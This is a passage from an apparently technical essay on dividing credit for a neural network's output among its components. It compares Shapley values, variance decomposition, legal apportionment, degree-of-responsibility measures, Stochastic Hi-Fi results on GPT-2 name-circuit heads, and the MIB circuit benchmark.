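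Lewontin recommended studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction, the full table of traits that result from every combination of genotype and environment. One of the few real examples available in 1974 came from survival tests of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly at all three temperatures, but most responded to temperature in different ways and their curves crossed, so the best genotype depended on the temperature. The value function v is the same kind of table, with two settings for each component.

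A good objection to the strongest form of Lewontin's claim is that whether two causes interact depends on the scale, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Suppose the gate rises from 0.5 to 1 and the signal from 2 to 10, so that the output, their product, rises from 1 to 10. The gate doubled the output and the signal multiplied it by five, whichever changed first. On a logarithmic scale, the gate accounts for about 30 per cent of the rise and the signal for about 70 per cent.

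This is a real division of credit for the ratio, but not for the amount. The amount rose by 9, which the Shapley value divides into 3 and 6, or 33 and 67 per cent. Ratios are also awkward in a network, because the residual stream adds the contributions of different components. They cannot be used if a baseline is zero or the signal changes sign, and those are the cases where the gate's share causes the most trouble.

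### Dividing the variation instead

Geneticists avoided the problem of bricks and mortar by dividing a trait's variation across a population instead of the trait itself. Their method, analysis of variance, assigns part of the variance to each cause and part to the interaction. We can do the same for a gate and a signal across many prompts. Suppose the gate is 1 on a fraction p of prompts and otherwise 0, the signal is 10 on a fraction q and otherwise 0, and the two vary independently. The parts are

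gate: 100 q² p(1 − p)

signal: 100 p² q(1 − q)

interaction: 100 pq(1 − p)(1 − q)

| Gate open | Signal on | Gate's part | Signal's part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of prompts | 50% of prompts | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

The network multiplies the same two numbers in every row and only the prompts differ, but the credit shifts to whichever component varies more evenly between its two states. Lewontin calls such an analysis local because its result depends on the population as well as the mechanism.

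The parts don't predict the effects of interventions either. In the first row, the output has a variance of 18.75, and holding the gate open on every prompt raises it to 25, even though this removes one source of variation. The interaction is also easy to underestimate. It makes up only 9 per cent of the variance in the last two rows, although the output is purely a product. Lewontin warns that studying a narrow range of conditions usually gives this result, so a small measured interaction is poor grounds for assuming that causes add in general.

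These figures can still be used to study why the output varies across a particular set of prompts. But Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring causal efficacy even in a population. Northcott also reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment for a trait in a single organism. The equivalent task for a network is dividing its output on one prompt among internal causes.

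### Shares with a purpose

These arguments show that the mechanism and the activations do not determine a division, but a purpose might. For example, when several people wrongfully injure someone, a court has to decide how much each should pay.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, treat this as a cooperative game. The players are the people who caused the harm, and v(S) is the damage that those in S would have caused without the others. They set two limits on what a court may ask. Each person should pay at least the damage they would have caused alone, and at most the additional damage that resulted from their involvement. Applied to the invented components, the limits are the solo effect and the removal effect:

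| Case | Least that each should pay | Most that each should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 5 |
| Gate | 0 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 10 | 0 |

Only the additive case has a single acceptable division. In the gate case, any division of the 10 is acceptable. Ferey and Dehez call equal division the natural choice there, but a court may depart from it if one person was more negligent. When either component suffices, the limits contradict each other, so no division can satisfy them. Ferey and Dehez's *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* nevertheless uses the Shapley value to assess each person's contribution in such cases.

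Ferey and Dehez focus on injuries that happen in sequence, such as a road accident followed by a surgeon's mistake. Suppose the first person causes damage of 4, the second makes it worse by 6, and the second would have done no damage without the first. The first should pay between 4 and 10, and the second between 0 and 6. The Shapley value splits the additional 6 equally, so the first pays 7 and the second pays 3. If a court finds the second person twice as much at fault, it can divide the 6 into 2 and 4, so the first pays 6 and the second pays 4. This follows the American Law Institute's recommendation that courts divide damage by causation as far as possible and then by responsibility.

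The second step uses the weighted version of the Shapley value mentioned earlier. For games like these, every division within the limits corresponds to some set of weights. The weights can therefore express any acceptable judgement about fault, but the court has to get that judgement from evidence about how people behaved, not from the table of damages.

Another possible purpose is to encourage care. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that the Shapley value gives people the best incentives when they act simultaneously, whereas testing only whether the harm would have happened without each person can lead to inefficient behaviour.

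These are good reasons for using Shapley values in court, but they don't apply to a network, where no victim has to receive exactly 10 and a gate has neither fault nor incentives. The nearest equivalent is the earlier example of random failures, where the Shapley value is exactly a component's average contribution over all failure rates. For a researcher who wants to know that average, the Shapley value is the correct share because it answers that question.

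### Degrees of causation

Some philosophers think that causation comes in degrees. If it does, shares would have something to measure that doesn't depend on our purpose in assigning them. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, points out how much ordinary thought relies on the idea, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reply that we can usually answer such questions without degrees of causation. One factory caused more *pollution* than the other, and we can measure the amount of pollution. This works well because the two discharges add. When an effect doesn't divide this way, they recommend naming whatever else differs between the causes, such as how likely the effect would have been without each one.

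They illustrate the problem with an imagined account of how they wrote their own paper. One author had the idea, without which there might have been no paper. Another put in the most hours, on tasks anyone could have done. A third wrote most of the words. The question of who contributed most has no useful answer until someone specifies whether to count ideas, hours or words. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* similarly examines the different things lawyers can mean by calling one cause more important than another.

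In the earlier example of a signal of 10 with two interchangeable gates, the Shapley value gives the signal 6.67 and each gate 1.67. In 2009, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a measure based on how often a cause is a necessary part of a set that is sufficient for the effect. Three sets are sufficient here: the signal with the first gate, the signal with the second, and all three together. The signal is necessary in all three sets and each gate in only one, so dividing the 10 in proportion gives the signal 6 and each gate 2. Both measures are reasonable summaries, and no fact about the network makes 6.67 more correct than 6.

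Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility, from 2004, does not divide a total at all. It is

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. In a vote of 6 to 5, every member of the majority is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

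For components, we can take the outcome to be that the output reaches 10.

| Case | Shapley shares | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and signal | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Gate in two necessary factors, and signal | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Either suffices, both acting | 5, 5 | ½, ½ |
| A acts, B is a dormant backup | 5, 5 | 1, 0 |

The gate and the signal are each decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. Splitting the gate into necessary factors lowers the signal's Shapley share but doesn't change its responsibility. When either component suffices and both are acting, the output depends on one only after we switch off the other, so each has a responsibility of ½.

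In the last row, no rule based only on v can distinguish the dormant backup from a component that is acting. Chockler and Halpern's definition can, because it uses what each component actually did. It lets us hold the backup at its actual output of zero without counting this as a change. Changing A alone then changes the output, and the backup gets no responsibility.

This measure describes what happened on the prompt better, but it also requires an arbitrary choice. Responsibility is always for a particular outcome, so a researcher has to choose the threshold that defines the outcome. In the additive case, each component is decisive for an output of 10, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the outcome is only that the output is positive, either component suffices and each has a responsibility of ½. The measure also doesn't distinguish a gate from its signal, since both are decisive.

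### Causes and conditions

In everyday language, we distinguish between two causes even when both are necessary. When someone strikes a match, we say the strike caused the flame and the oxygen was only a condition, though the flame needed both. A gate that is always open seems rather like the oxygen.

Baron and colleagues compare two measures, necessity and sufficiency, on a forest fire started by lightning. Oxygen scores higher on necessity because nothing burns without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started the fire without lightning. Lightning scores higher on sufficiency because a strike makes a fire much more likely than the presence of oxygen does, since forests always contain oxygen but seldom catch fire.

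The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained the distinction by what is normal in the circumstances. Oxygen is normally present and the strike is not, so we call the strike the cause. In an industrial process that keeps oxygen out, we would call an oxygen leak the cause. Some later accounts also count rules and expectations as part of what is normal. If the flowers die because nobody watered them, we blame the gardener, who was expected to water them, and not the neighbours.

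Frequency is the easier kind of normality to measure in a network. Suppose again that the gate and signal vary independently across prompts and are both active on the current one. The Shapley shares below use each component's average as its baseline.

| | Gate open on 99% of prompts, signal on 1% | Gate open on 1% of prompts, signal on 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of output when the gate is open | 1% | 99% |
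| Chance of output when the signal is on | 99% | 1% |
| Gate's Shapley share | 0.05 | 9.85 |
| Signal's Shapley share | 9.85 | 0.05 |
| Fall in output if either is set to zero | 10 | 10 |

So in one defensible sense, a gate that is nearly always open is a condition and one that rarely opens is a cause. A researcher who uses mean ablation already makes this distinction, perhaps without noticing, because a component at its usual value gets almost no credit. The distinction helps explain why the output on this prompt is unusual, but it doesn't justify ignoring the gate in the first column, since closing that gate would still remove the whole output.

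The distinction between cause and condition also depends on which prompts count as normal. A gate that opens whenever the text is in French opens rarely in a mostly English collection and always in a French one. On the same French prompt, the gate would therefore be a cause relative to the English collection and a condition relative to the French one. If the gate and the signal are equally rare, normality does not distinguish them, and their shares are equal again.

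### Rules that drop symmetry

A researcher who has a reason to treat two components differently can use a rule without the symmetry axiom. The simplest such rule is the weighted Shapley value. If the signal has three times the weight of the gate, the signal gets 7.5 and the gate gets 2.5.

Weights can fix one of the problems with equal division. If a researcher redescribes the gate as two necessary factors and splits its weight between them, the signal keeps its 7.5 instead of losing credit. This fix fails if the gate turns out to be two interchangeable copies, because splitting its weight between them raises the signal's share from 7.5 to 9.64. A more serious problem is that the calculation can't justify the weights. The ratio of 3 to 1 in the result is the same ratio that was put in, so the result is no evidence for it.

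Another way to drop symmetry is to restrict the orders in which components can join. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, summarise several methods that use causal knowledge in this field. Asymmetric Shapley values are the variant described earlier that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. With two components, the causal direction decides which of these columns applies:

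| Case | Shares of A and B if A joins first | Shares of A and B if B joins first |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| A is the gate, B is the signal | 0 and 10 | 10 and 0 |
| Either suffices | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |

In the gate case, the second component to join gets all the credit, while the first gets it when either component suffices. If we let the gate join first with probability π, it gets 10(1 − π) on average and the signal gets 10π. Every division of the 10 then corresponds to a value of π, so the share only reflects the researcher's choice of π.

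### Causal value functions

Other methods use causal knowledge to change v but keep the same averaging. Parafita and colleagues explain why with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Education affects seniority, so a method that sets a person's education but draws their seniority at random misses part of education's effect. A method that draws the other values from people with the same education wrongly treats education as though it affected age.

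Causal Shapley values avoid both problems by defining v through interventions that set the components in S to their actual values and let the others respond as they naturally would. The do-SHAP method does the same and works with a complete causal graph. Neither method needs to drop symmetry, since both can average over every order.

Suppose A relays information to B inside a network, and only B writes to the output. The output is 10 when both are active.

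| Treatment of absent components | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Shares of A and B, A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Left to respond | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 and 0 |

In the first row, A has no effect while B is at baseline, and B has no signal to pass on while A is at baseline, so the relay looks like a gate and its signal. In the second row, restoring A makes B respond, and setting B directly to its actual activation is enough by itself, so the relay looks like a pair of substitutes. For a single component, the second kind of v is the denoising experiment described earlier.

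Parafita and colleagues observe that asymmetric Shapley values give more credit to earlier causes. That holds in the second row, but in the first the earlier component gets nothing. The network, the prompt and the causal order are the same in both rows, so the order alone does not determine which component gets more credit. Averaging over both orders gives each component 5 in both rows.

Shapley Flow handles relays by crediting the links between components instead of the components themselves. The links from A to B and from B to the output each get 10, because the same credit passes along both. In the earlier example where A writes 4 directly and B adds 1.5 times as much, A's direct link to the output gets 4, and the two links through B get 6 each. A therefore passes on 10 in total, which matches the effect of removing A, and B passes on 6.

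Shapley Flow is a clear improvement for components in sequence, since a researcher no longer has to choose between crediting an early component and crediting the later one that carries its effect. It does not help when a gate and a signal are multiplied, because each has its own link into the multiplication and Shapley Flow averages over which link changes first. With zero baselines, each link gets 5, half of the product.

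### What the order of the layers can justify

Causal methods are easier to defend for networks than for most other data, because a network's architecture shows exactly which components can affect which, and a researcher can carry out any intervention. Parafita and colleagues, by contrast, have to assume that they know the causal graph of salaries and then estimate the effects of interventions that nobody performed.

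Layer order is good evidence about influence, because within one forward pass a component in layer 8 cannot change one in layer 3. The later component may therefore pass on credit that came from the earlier one, but not the reverse. This justifies letting later components respond when an earlier one changes, and drawing the links of Shapley Flow in one direction.

Layer order does not justify giving more credit to one side of a product. Suppose a gate in layer 3 multiplies a signal in layer 5. Adding components in layer order credits the gate with 0 and the signal with 10. If a second network computes the signal in layer 3 and the gate in layer 5, the same rule reverses the credits. Yet both networks multiply the same two numbers, and in both the gate decides how much of the signal gets through.

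Many gates have no causal order relative to the signals they gate. In a SwiGLU block, the gate and the up-projection are computed in parallel from the same input, and neither affects the other. Their values may still be correlated because earlier components affect both, but that correlation doesn't imply a causal order between them. Janzing and colleagues similarly argue that the relations among a model's inputs in the outside world are irrelevant to how each input affects the output when someone sets it directly.

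A researcher can use layer order directly to measure how much each layer adds to what the earlier layers have already produced, by restoring the layers from first to last and recording each change in the output. The gate in layer 3 then adds 0 and the signal in layer 5 adds 10. But starting with the intact network and removing the layers from first to last follows layer order equally well. Removing the gate lowers the output by 10, and removing the signal afterwards changes nothing, so the gate gets 10 and the signal gets 0.

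## What can be reported instead of one share per component?

When restoring the layers gives credit to different components than removing them does, a single share per component can only reflect one result or the average of the two. Several other kinds of report avoid this, and an earlier example is enough to compare them. In that example, a gate of 1 multiplies a signal of 10, a third component independently adds 6, and every baseline is zero.

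| Active components | v |
|---|---|
| None, gate alone or signal alone | 0 |
| Third alone, or third with either the gate or the signal | 6 |
| Gate and signal | 10 |
| All three | 16 |

The Shapley shares are 5, 5 and 6. The third component ranks first, although removing the gate or the signal would do more damage.

### The range of a component's effects

One alternative is to report how much a component's marginal contribution varies with the other components present. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) introduced such a method, Hi-Fi, for the inputs of a regression. It measures how much a variable improves the prediction when it is added to different sets of other variables. The original method fits a new model for each set, so it measures what a model could learn from those variables. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*,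 Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) adapted it to a single trained network by replacing the absent parts' values instead of retraining.

Their version, Stochastic Hi-Fi, takes three numbers for each component: its smallest marginal contribution to any set of the others, its solo effect and its largest marginal contribution. From these it defines

unique part = smallest

redundant part = solo effect − smallest

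synergistic part = largest − solo effect

The three parts sum to the largest marginal contribution. For either component in the four invented cases, they are

| Case | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cancelling | −10 | 20 | 0 |

The profile distinguishes the three cases that all have Shapley shares of 5 and 5. In the three-component example, the gate and the signal each get a synergistic part of 10, and the third component gets a unique part of 6.

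The names of the parts can mislead, however. If we measure "Rome" minus "Paris" instead of "Paris" minus "Rome", the gate's contributions become 0 without the signal and −10 with it, so its profile changes from (0, 0, 10) to (−10, 10, 0). The 10 that was labelled synergy is now labelled redundancy, although the gate and the signal each still have an effect only when the other is present. Reporting the smallest, solo and largest contributions themselves avoids this problem, because reversing the output measure then only reverses their signs and swaps the smallest with the largest.

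An extreme may also come from a single unusual context. If ten components multiply together to give 10, each has a synergistic part of 10, the same as a gate with one partner, but each makes a difference in only one of its 512 contexts. That context matters a great deal because it is the intact model. Another network could have the same profile even if its extreme came from a combination of missing components that never occurs in normal use.

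It helps to report which set of other components produced each extreme. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) applies Hi-Fi to individual cases in data on air pollution and Alzheimer's disease, and uses these sets to identify the variables that are redundant or synergistic with the one under study. For the gate, the set that gives the largest contribution contains the signal, so the report would show that the signal is the gate's partner.

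A researcher can also show the contributions without summarising them. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds variables in random orders and plots the two contributions of each pair, grouped by which member came first. For the gate and signal, the points are (0, 10) when the gate comes first and (10, 0) when the signal does. Two components that can each produce the full 10 give the same two points but for the opposite orders, so the two cases would look identical without the grouping.

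### Ten heads in the name circuit

Aghilar and colleagues tested Stochastic Hi-Fi on ten heads from GPT-2 small's name circuit. Ten heads form 1,024 sets, few enough to run every one. The baseline was each head's mean activation on sentences with different names, and v was the average logit difference over 30 prompts. Repeating this for five samples of prompts took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

| Head | Role | Smallest | Solo | Largest | Redundant part | Synergistic part |
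|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |

A single share doesn't show how a head's effect varies across contexts. Restoring L10H0 alone among the ten heads lowers the logit difference by 0.235, but restoring it in its best context raises the logit difference by 0.783. Restoring L8H6 raises the logit difference in every context, by between 0.320 and 1.815.

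Aghilar and colleagues describe L10H0 and L9H9 as nearly invisible to activation patching. Their comparison uses the solo effect rather than the more common measure, the effect of removing one head from the intact model.

The solo effect of L9H9 also contrasts with its denoising effect of 2.575 in the earlier patching results. This is probably partly because denoising inserts the head's activation from the clean prompt, which already includes the effect of the S-inhibition heads. In the solo measurement, L9H9 computes its output without those heads, so its input lacks the information about which name to avoid. The two experiments also used different baselines.

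L9H6 has a redundant part of 1.368, nine times its solo effect. The head never helps that much in any context, so it cannot be duplicating that much help. The figure mostly reflects the harm of 1.214 that the head does in its worst context.

When Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 26 heads of the circuit, the profiles changed considerably. L9H6's solo effect went from 0.153 to −0.299, and L9H9's synergistic part from 0.586 to 2.560. Some change is inevitable, since a solo effect now means restoring one head while 25 others are at baseline. But L9H6's smallest contribution rose from −1.214 to −1.061, which should be impossible on the same prompts, because the larger analysis includes every context of the smaller one. The larger analysis probably missed the context where L9H6's contribution is lowest. At the speed of the first test, running all 67 million sets would take more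 than six months for one sample of prompts.

The method also scores pairs. A pair's synergy is its largest positive interaction in any context, and its redundancy is the size of its largest negative one. These scores keep information that an average can lose. In the earlier majority vote, two voters interact by +1 or −1 depending on the third. Faith-Shap gave the pair a score of zero, while this method gives it a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1.

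Among the ten heads, pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. The 26-head analysis gave a synergy of 0.475 and a redundancy of 0.045, and both results agree with the earlier removal experiments. The evidence for redundancy between heads with the same role is weaker. Aghilar and colleagues describe such pairs as mainly redundant, but their ten-head figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039). With 26 heads, redundancy slightly exceeds synergy for both groups.

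The sign problem appears here too. In the 26-head analysis, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads had a strongly negative balance of −0.877, which Aghilar and colleagues read as redundancy. But the earlier removal experiments suggest that the negative name movers' harmful effect depends on the S-inhibition heads.

### A theorem about three-way interactions

Aghilar and colleagues support their approach with a theorem about three-way XOR, a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If any input is random, the average output is ½ whatever the other two are, so the function has no solo effects or pair dividends, only a triple dividend of +½ or −½. Measured by the reduction in squared error, each input's profile is (0, 0, ½).

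According to the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, and so erase the interaction. This is true only if the index also scores triples:

| Index | Pair score if triples are also scored | Pair score if scores stop at pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ±1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | ±1/4 |
| Shapley interaction | ±1/4 | ±1/4 |

The proof uses the first column, since it assumes that a pair's score depends only on the pair's own dividend. But under that assumption the triple's score contains the whole ½, so the index loses nothing. It also shows that the three inputs act together, which three separate profiles of (0, 0, ½) do not. For example, four components would all have that profile if they formed two independent gate-and-signal pairs, each worth ½, or if they produced ½ only when all four were present.

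The theorem holds for a reader who looks only at the pair scores, and Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a universal impossibility result. It does not show that a list of scores for larger sets would fail.

They also report that their method recovers up to 411 times as much signal as pair scores on a network trained to compute this function. The theorem's numbers imply a ratio of 2 for the Shapley interaction index, because the pair's synergy is ½ and its score has magnitude ¼. A ratio of 411 requires a pair score of about 0.001. Averaging over inputs could produce this, since the scores of +¼ and −¼ would cancel, but then the ratio would be due more to the averaging than to the index.

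In another test, Aghilar and colleagues used data in which they knew each variable's role. The estimates correlated strongly with the true roles for unique parts (0.98) and pair synergy (0.91), but only weakly for redundant parts (0.19) and pair redundancy (0.26). The redundancy figures therefore deserve the least trust.

### Nested sets of components

Instead of scoring effects, a researcher can report which components are enough to produce the behaviour. Matryoshka Attribution, the mask-learning method of Arora and colleagues mentioned earlier, learns one order of importance, and the first k components in this order form the set of size k. Each set contains all the smaller ones, like Russian dolls. The training works as follows:

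1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Choose a set size k at random, along with an original prompt and a contrasting one.
3. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to k.
4. Run the model with these weights, using the mixing intervention described earlier.
5. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the model does better on the chosen measure, then repeat from step 2.

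Each component's weight is the sigmoid σ(score + c), where c is set so that the weights sum to k. Because k varies during training, the method has to order the components in a way that works reasonably well for every k.

Arora and colleagues prove that, with ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores after the first training step are proportional to each component's integrated-gradients share minus the average share. These shares are computed along a path that raises all the weights together from 0 to 1, and the middle of the path counts more than the ends. In the gate example, the shares are 5, 5 and 6, so the third component moves ahead. After that step, the weights are no longer equal, and the gate's gradient depends on the signal's current weight.

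On a benchmark described below, this later learning raised the method's score for attention heads and MLP blocks from 1.33 to 2.06. Without it, the method scored about the same as integrated gradients, which scored 1.29.

An order of importance still hides interactions. In the gate example, the best single component is the third, which gives 6, and the best pair is the gate and the signal, which give 10. No order can include both sets, because the best pair does not contain the third component. Starting with the third component gives 6 for one component and still 6 for two, because the gate and the signal each add nothing without the other. Starting with the gate and the signal gives 0 and then 10. The first order has the better average, so training that weights both sizes equally would select it.

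Real networks may not have this problem often. Arora and colleagues also tested two methods that train separately for each set size, so they can choose unrelated sets. On average, a larger set contained 97 per cent of a smaller set's components with the first method and 90 per cent with the second. Requiring nested sets therefore seems to do little harm on these tasks, though the overlap doesn't show which members of a set depend on each other.

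### What the benchmark rewards

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits. Its tasks include the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, across four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The leading entry in its public ranking, Matryoshka Attribution, ranks edges rather than whole components and has an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry.

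The score starts from a set's faithfulness:

faithfulness = [v(set) − v(none)] / [v(all) − v(none)]

A faithfulness of 1 means the set gives the same output as the whole model. The circuit performance ratio, or CPR, averages faithfulness over set sizes from empty to the whole model. A CPR of 5.6 means the chosen sets produced, on average, more than five times the logit difference of the whole model.

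A set of components can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out components that oppose the right answer. If we add a fourth component to the gate example that subtracts 8, the whole model gives 8 and the first three components give 16, so their faithfulness is 2. Such a set shows what could produce the answer strongly, but not how the model normally arrives at 8.

MIB also measures the circuit-model distance (CMD), the average gap between faithfulness and 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including behaviour we might not want. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. A method that ranks components by the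 size of their effect, regardless of sign, gives the component that subtracts 8 a high rank, so it enters the circuit early. That component alone has a faithfulness of −1, which is further from 1 than the faithfulness of an empty set.

Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR. Very high faithfulness at some set sizes can hide poor results at others, and large sets dominate the average. Even adding components in random order scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the last half are added. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which is the proportion of prompts on which the set still ranks the right answer higher, averaged over set sizes with more weight on small sets.

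| Method for ranking edges (validation data) | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Matryoshka, all set sizes equally likely | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka, small sets more likely | 6.29 | 0.92 |

The large lead in CPR does not carry over to compactness. These results support Arora and colleagues' view that researchers should choose the training objective to suit the question, but they don't show that one order of importance is the true one.

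In the same tests, ranking heads and MLP blocks by their solo effects (restoring each one alone) produced an average CPR of 0.28, hardly better than chance, compared with 1.15 for ranking them by the effect of removing each one. We would expect this if most of the important components need others to work, as the gate needs its signal.

### Grouping, two effects or the whole table

The simplest way to avoid much of this difficulty is to report the gate and its signal as one unit. That unit then has an effect of 10 and the third component an effect of 6, whether we add them or remove them. The order of importance also becomes unambiguous, because the best single choice is the combined unit, which gives 10, and adding the third component brings the total to 16.

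The architecture often suggests the right group. In a SwiGLU block, scoring whole neurons avoids splitting the product of gate and up-projection. A researcher can check any group by comparing the effect of adding it to nothing with the effect of removing it from the intact model. In the earlier example of a gate that controls signals of 2, 3 and 5, adding the gate and the first signal contributes 2, but removing them reduces the total by 10. The two effects match only when the group includes the gate and all three signals.

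Grouping makes set sizes harder to compare, because one unit may contain much more of the network than another. MIB deals with a similar problem by counting a component as all of its outgoing edges. Grouping also doesn't show how the parts of a unit work together, so it is better suited to studying what the unit does than to studying the gate itself.

If the gate and signal need to stay separate, the next simplest report gives each component's effect when added alone, its effect when removed from the intact model, and the difference. In the example, these are 0, 10 and 10 for both the gate and the signal, and 6, 6 and 0 for the third component. A reader can see that the gate's effect depends on something else and that the third component's effect probably does not.

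These two effects can still miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other components are present and others are missing. In a majority vote of three, adding one voter to an empty group or removing one from the full group doesn't change the result, so both effects are zero for every voter, although the three together produce the entire output. The largest contribution in Stochastic Hi-Fi is 1, which reveals the interaction.

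With few components, there is little reason not to publish the value of v for every set of components. Readers can then calculate the Shapley values, the interaction indices, the range of each component's effects or the best set of any size. A list of the non-zero dividends gives the same information more briefly. In the gate example, the list has two entries, 10 for the gate and signal together and 6 for the third component.

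| Report | What it gives for the gate | Model runs per prompt for 10 components | Main thing it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 10, shared with the signal | 20 for both effects of 9 units | How the unit works inside |
| Effects of adding and removing | 0 and 10 | 22 | Partners and intermediate contexts |
| Smallest, solo and largest effects | 0, 0 and 10 | 1,024 | Partners, unless it lists the contexts |
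| Full table of v | Its effect in every context | 1,024 | Which component is the gate |

Learning an order takes one training run for a whole set of prompts, rather than separate runs for each prompt. For heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues used 500 training steps. The numbers in the table grow at very different rates. For the 234 heads and MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B, measuring both single effects takes 470 runs per prompt, while a full table is impossible. A reasonable compromise is to measure both effects for every component, then make a full table for the few with the largest differences. This could still overlook components like the majority voters, and the change from ten heads to 26 shows that the results would depend on which components the researcher selected.

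All four reports depend on the baseline, and none identifies which component is the gate. Recording more than one output can help identify it. Suppose the signal adds 10 to the logit for "Paris" on a prompt about France and 10 to the logit for "Berlin" on a prompt about Germany. On the France prompt, closing the gate lowers the "Paris" logit by 10 and leaves "Berlin" unchanged. Replacing the signal with the one from the Germany prompt also lowers "Paris" by 10, but raises "Berlin" by 10. The model calculates both logits in every run, so reporting the second one takes no extra computation.
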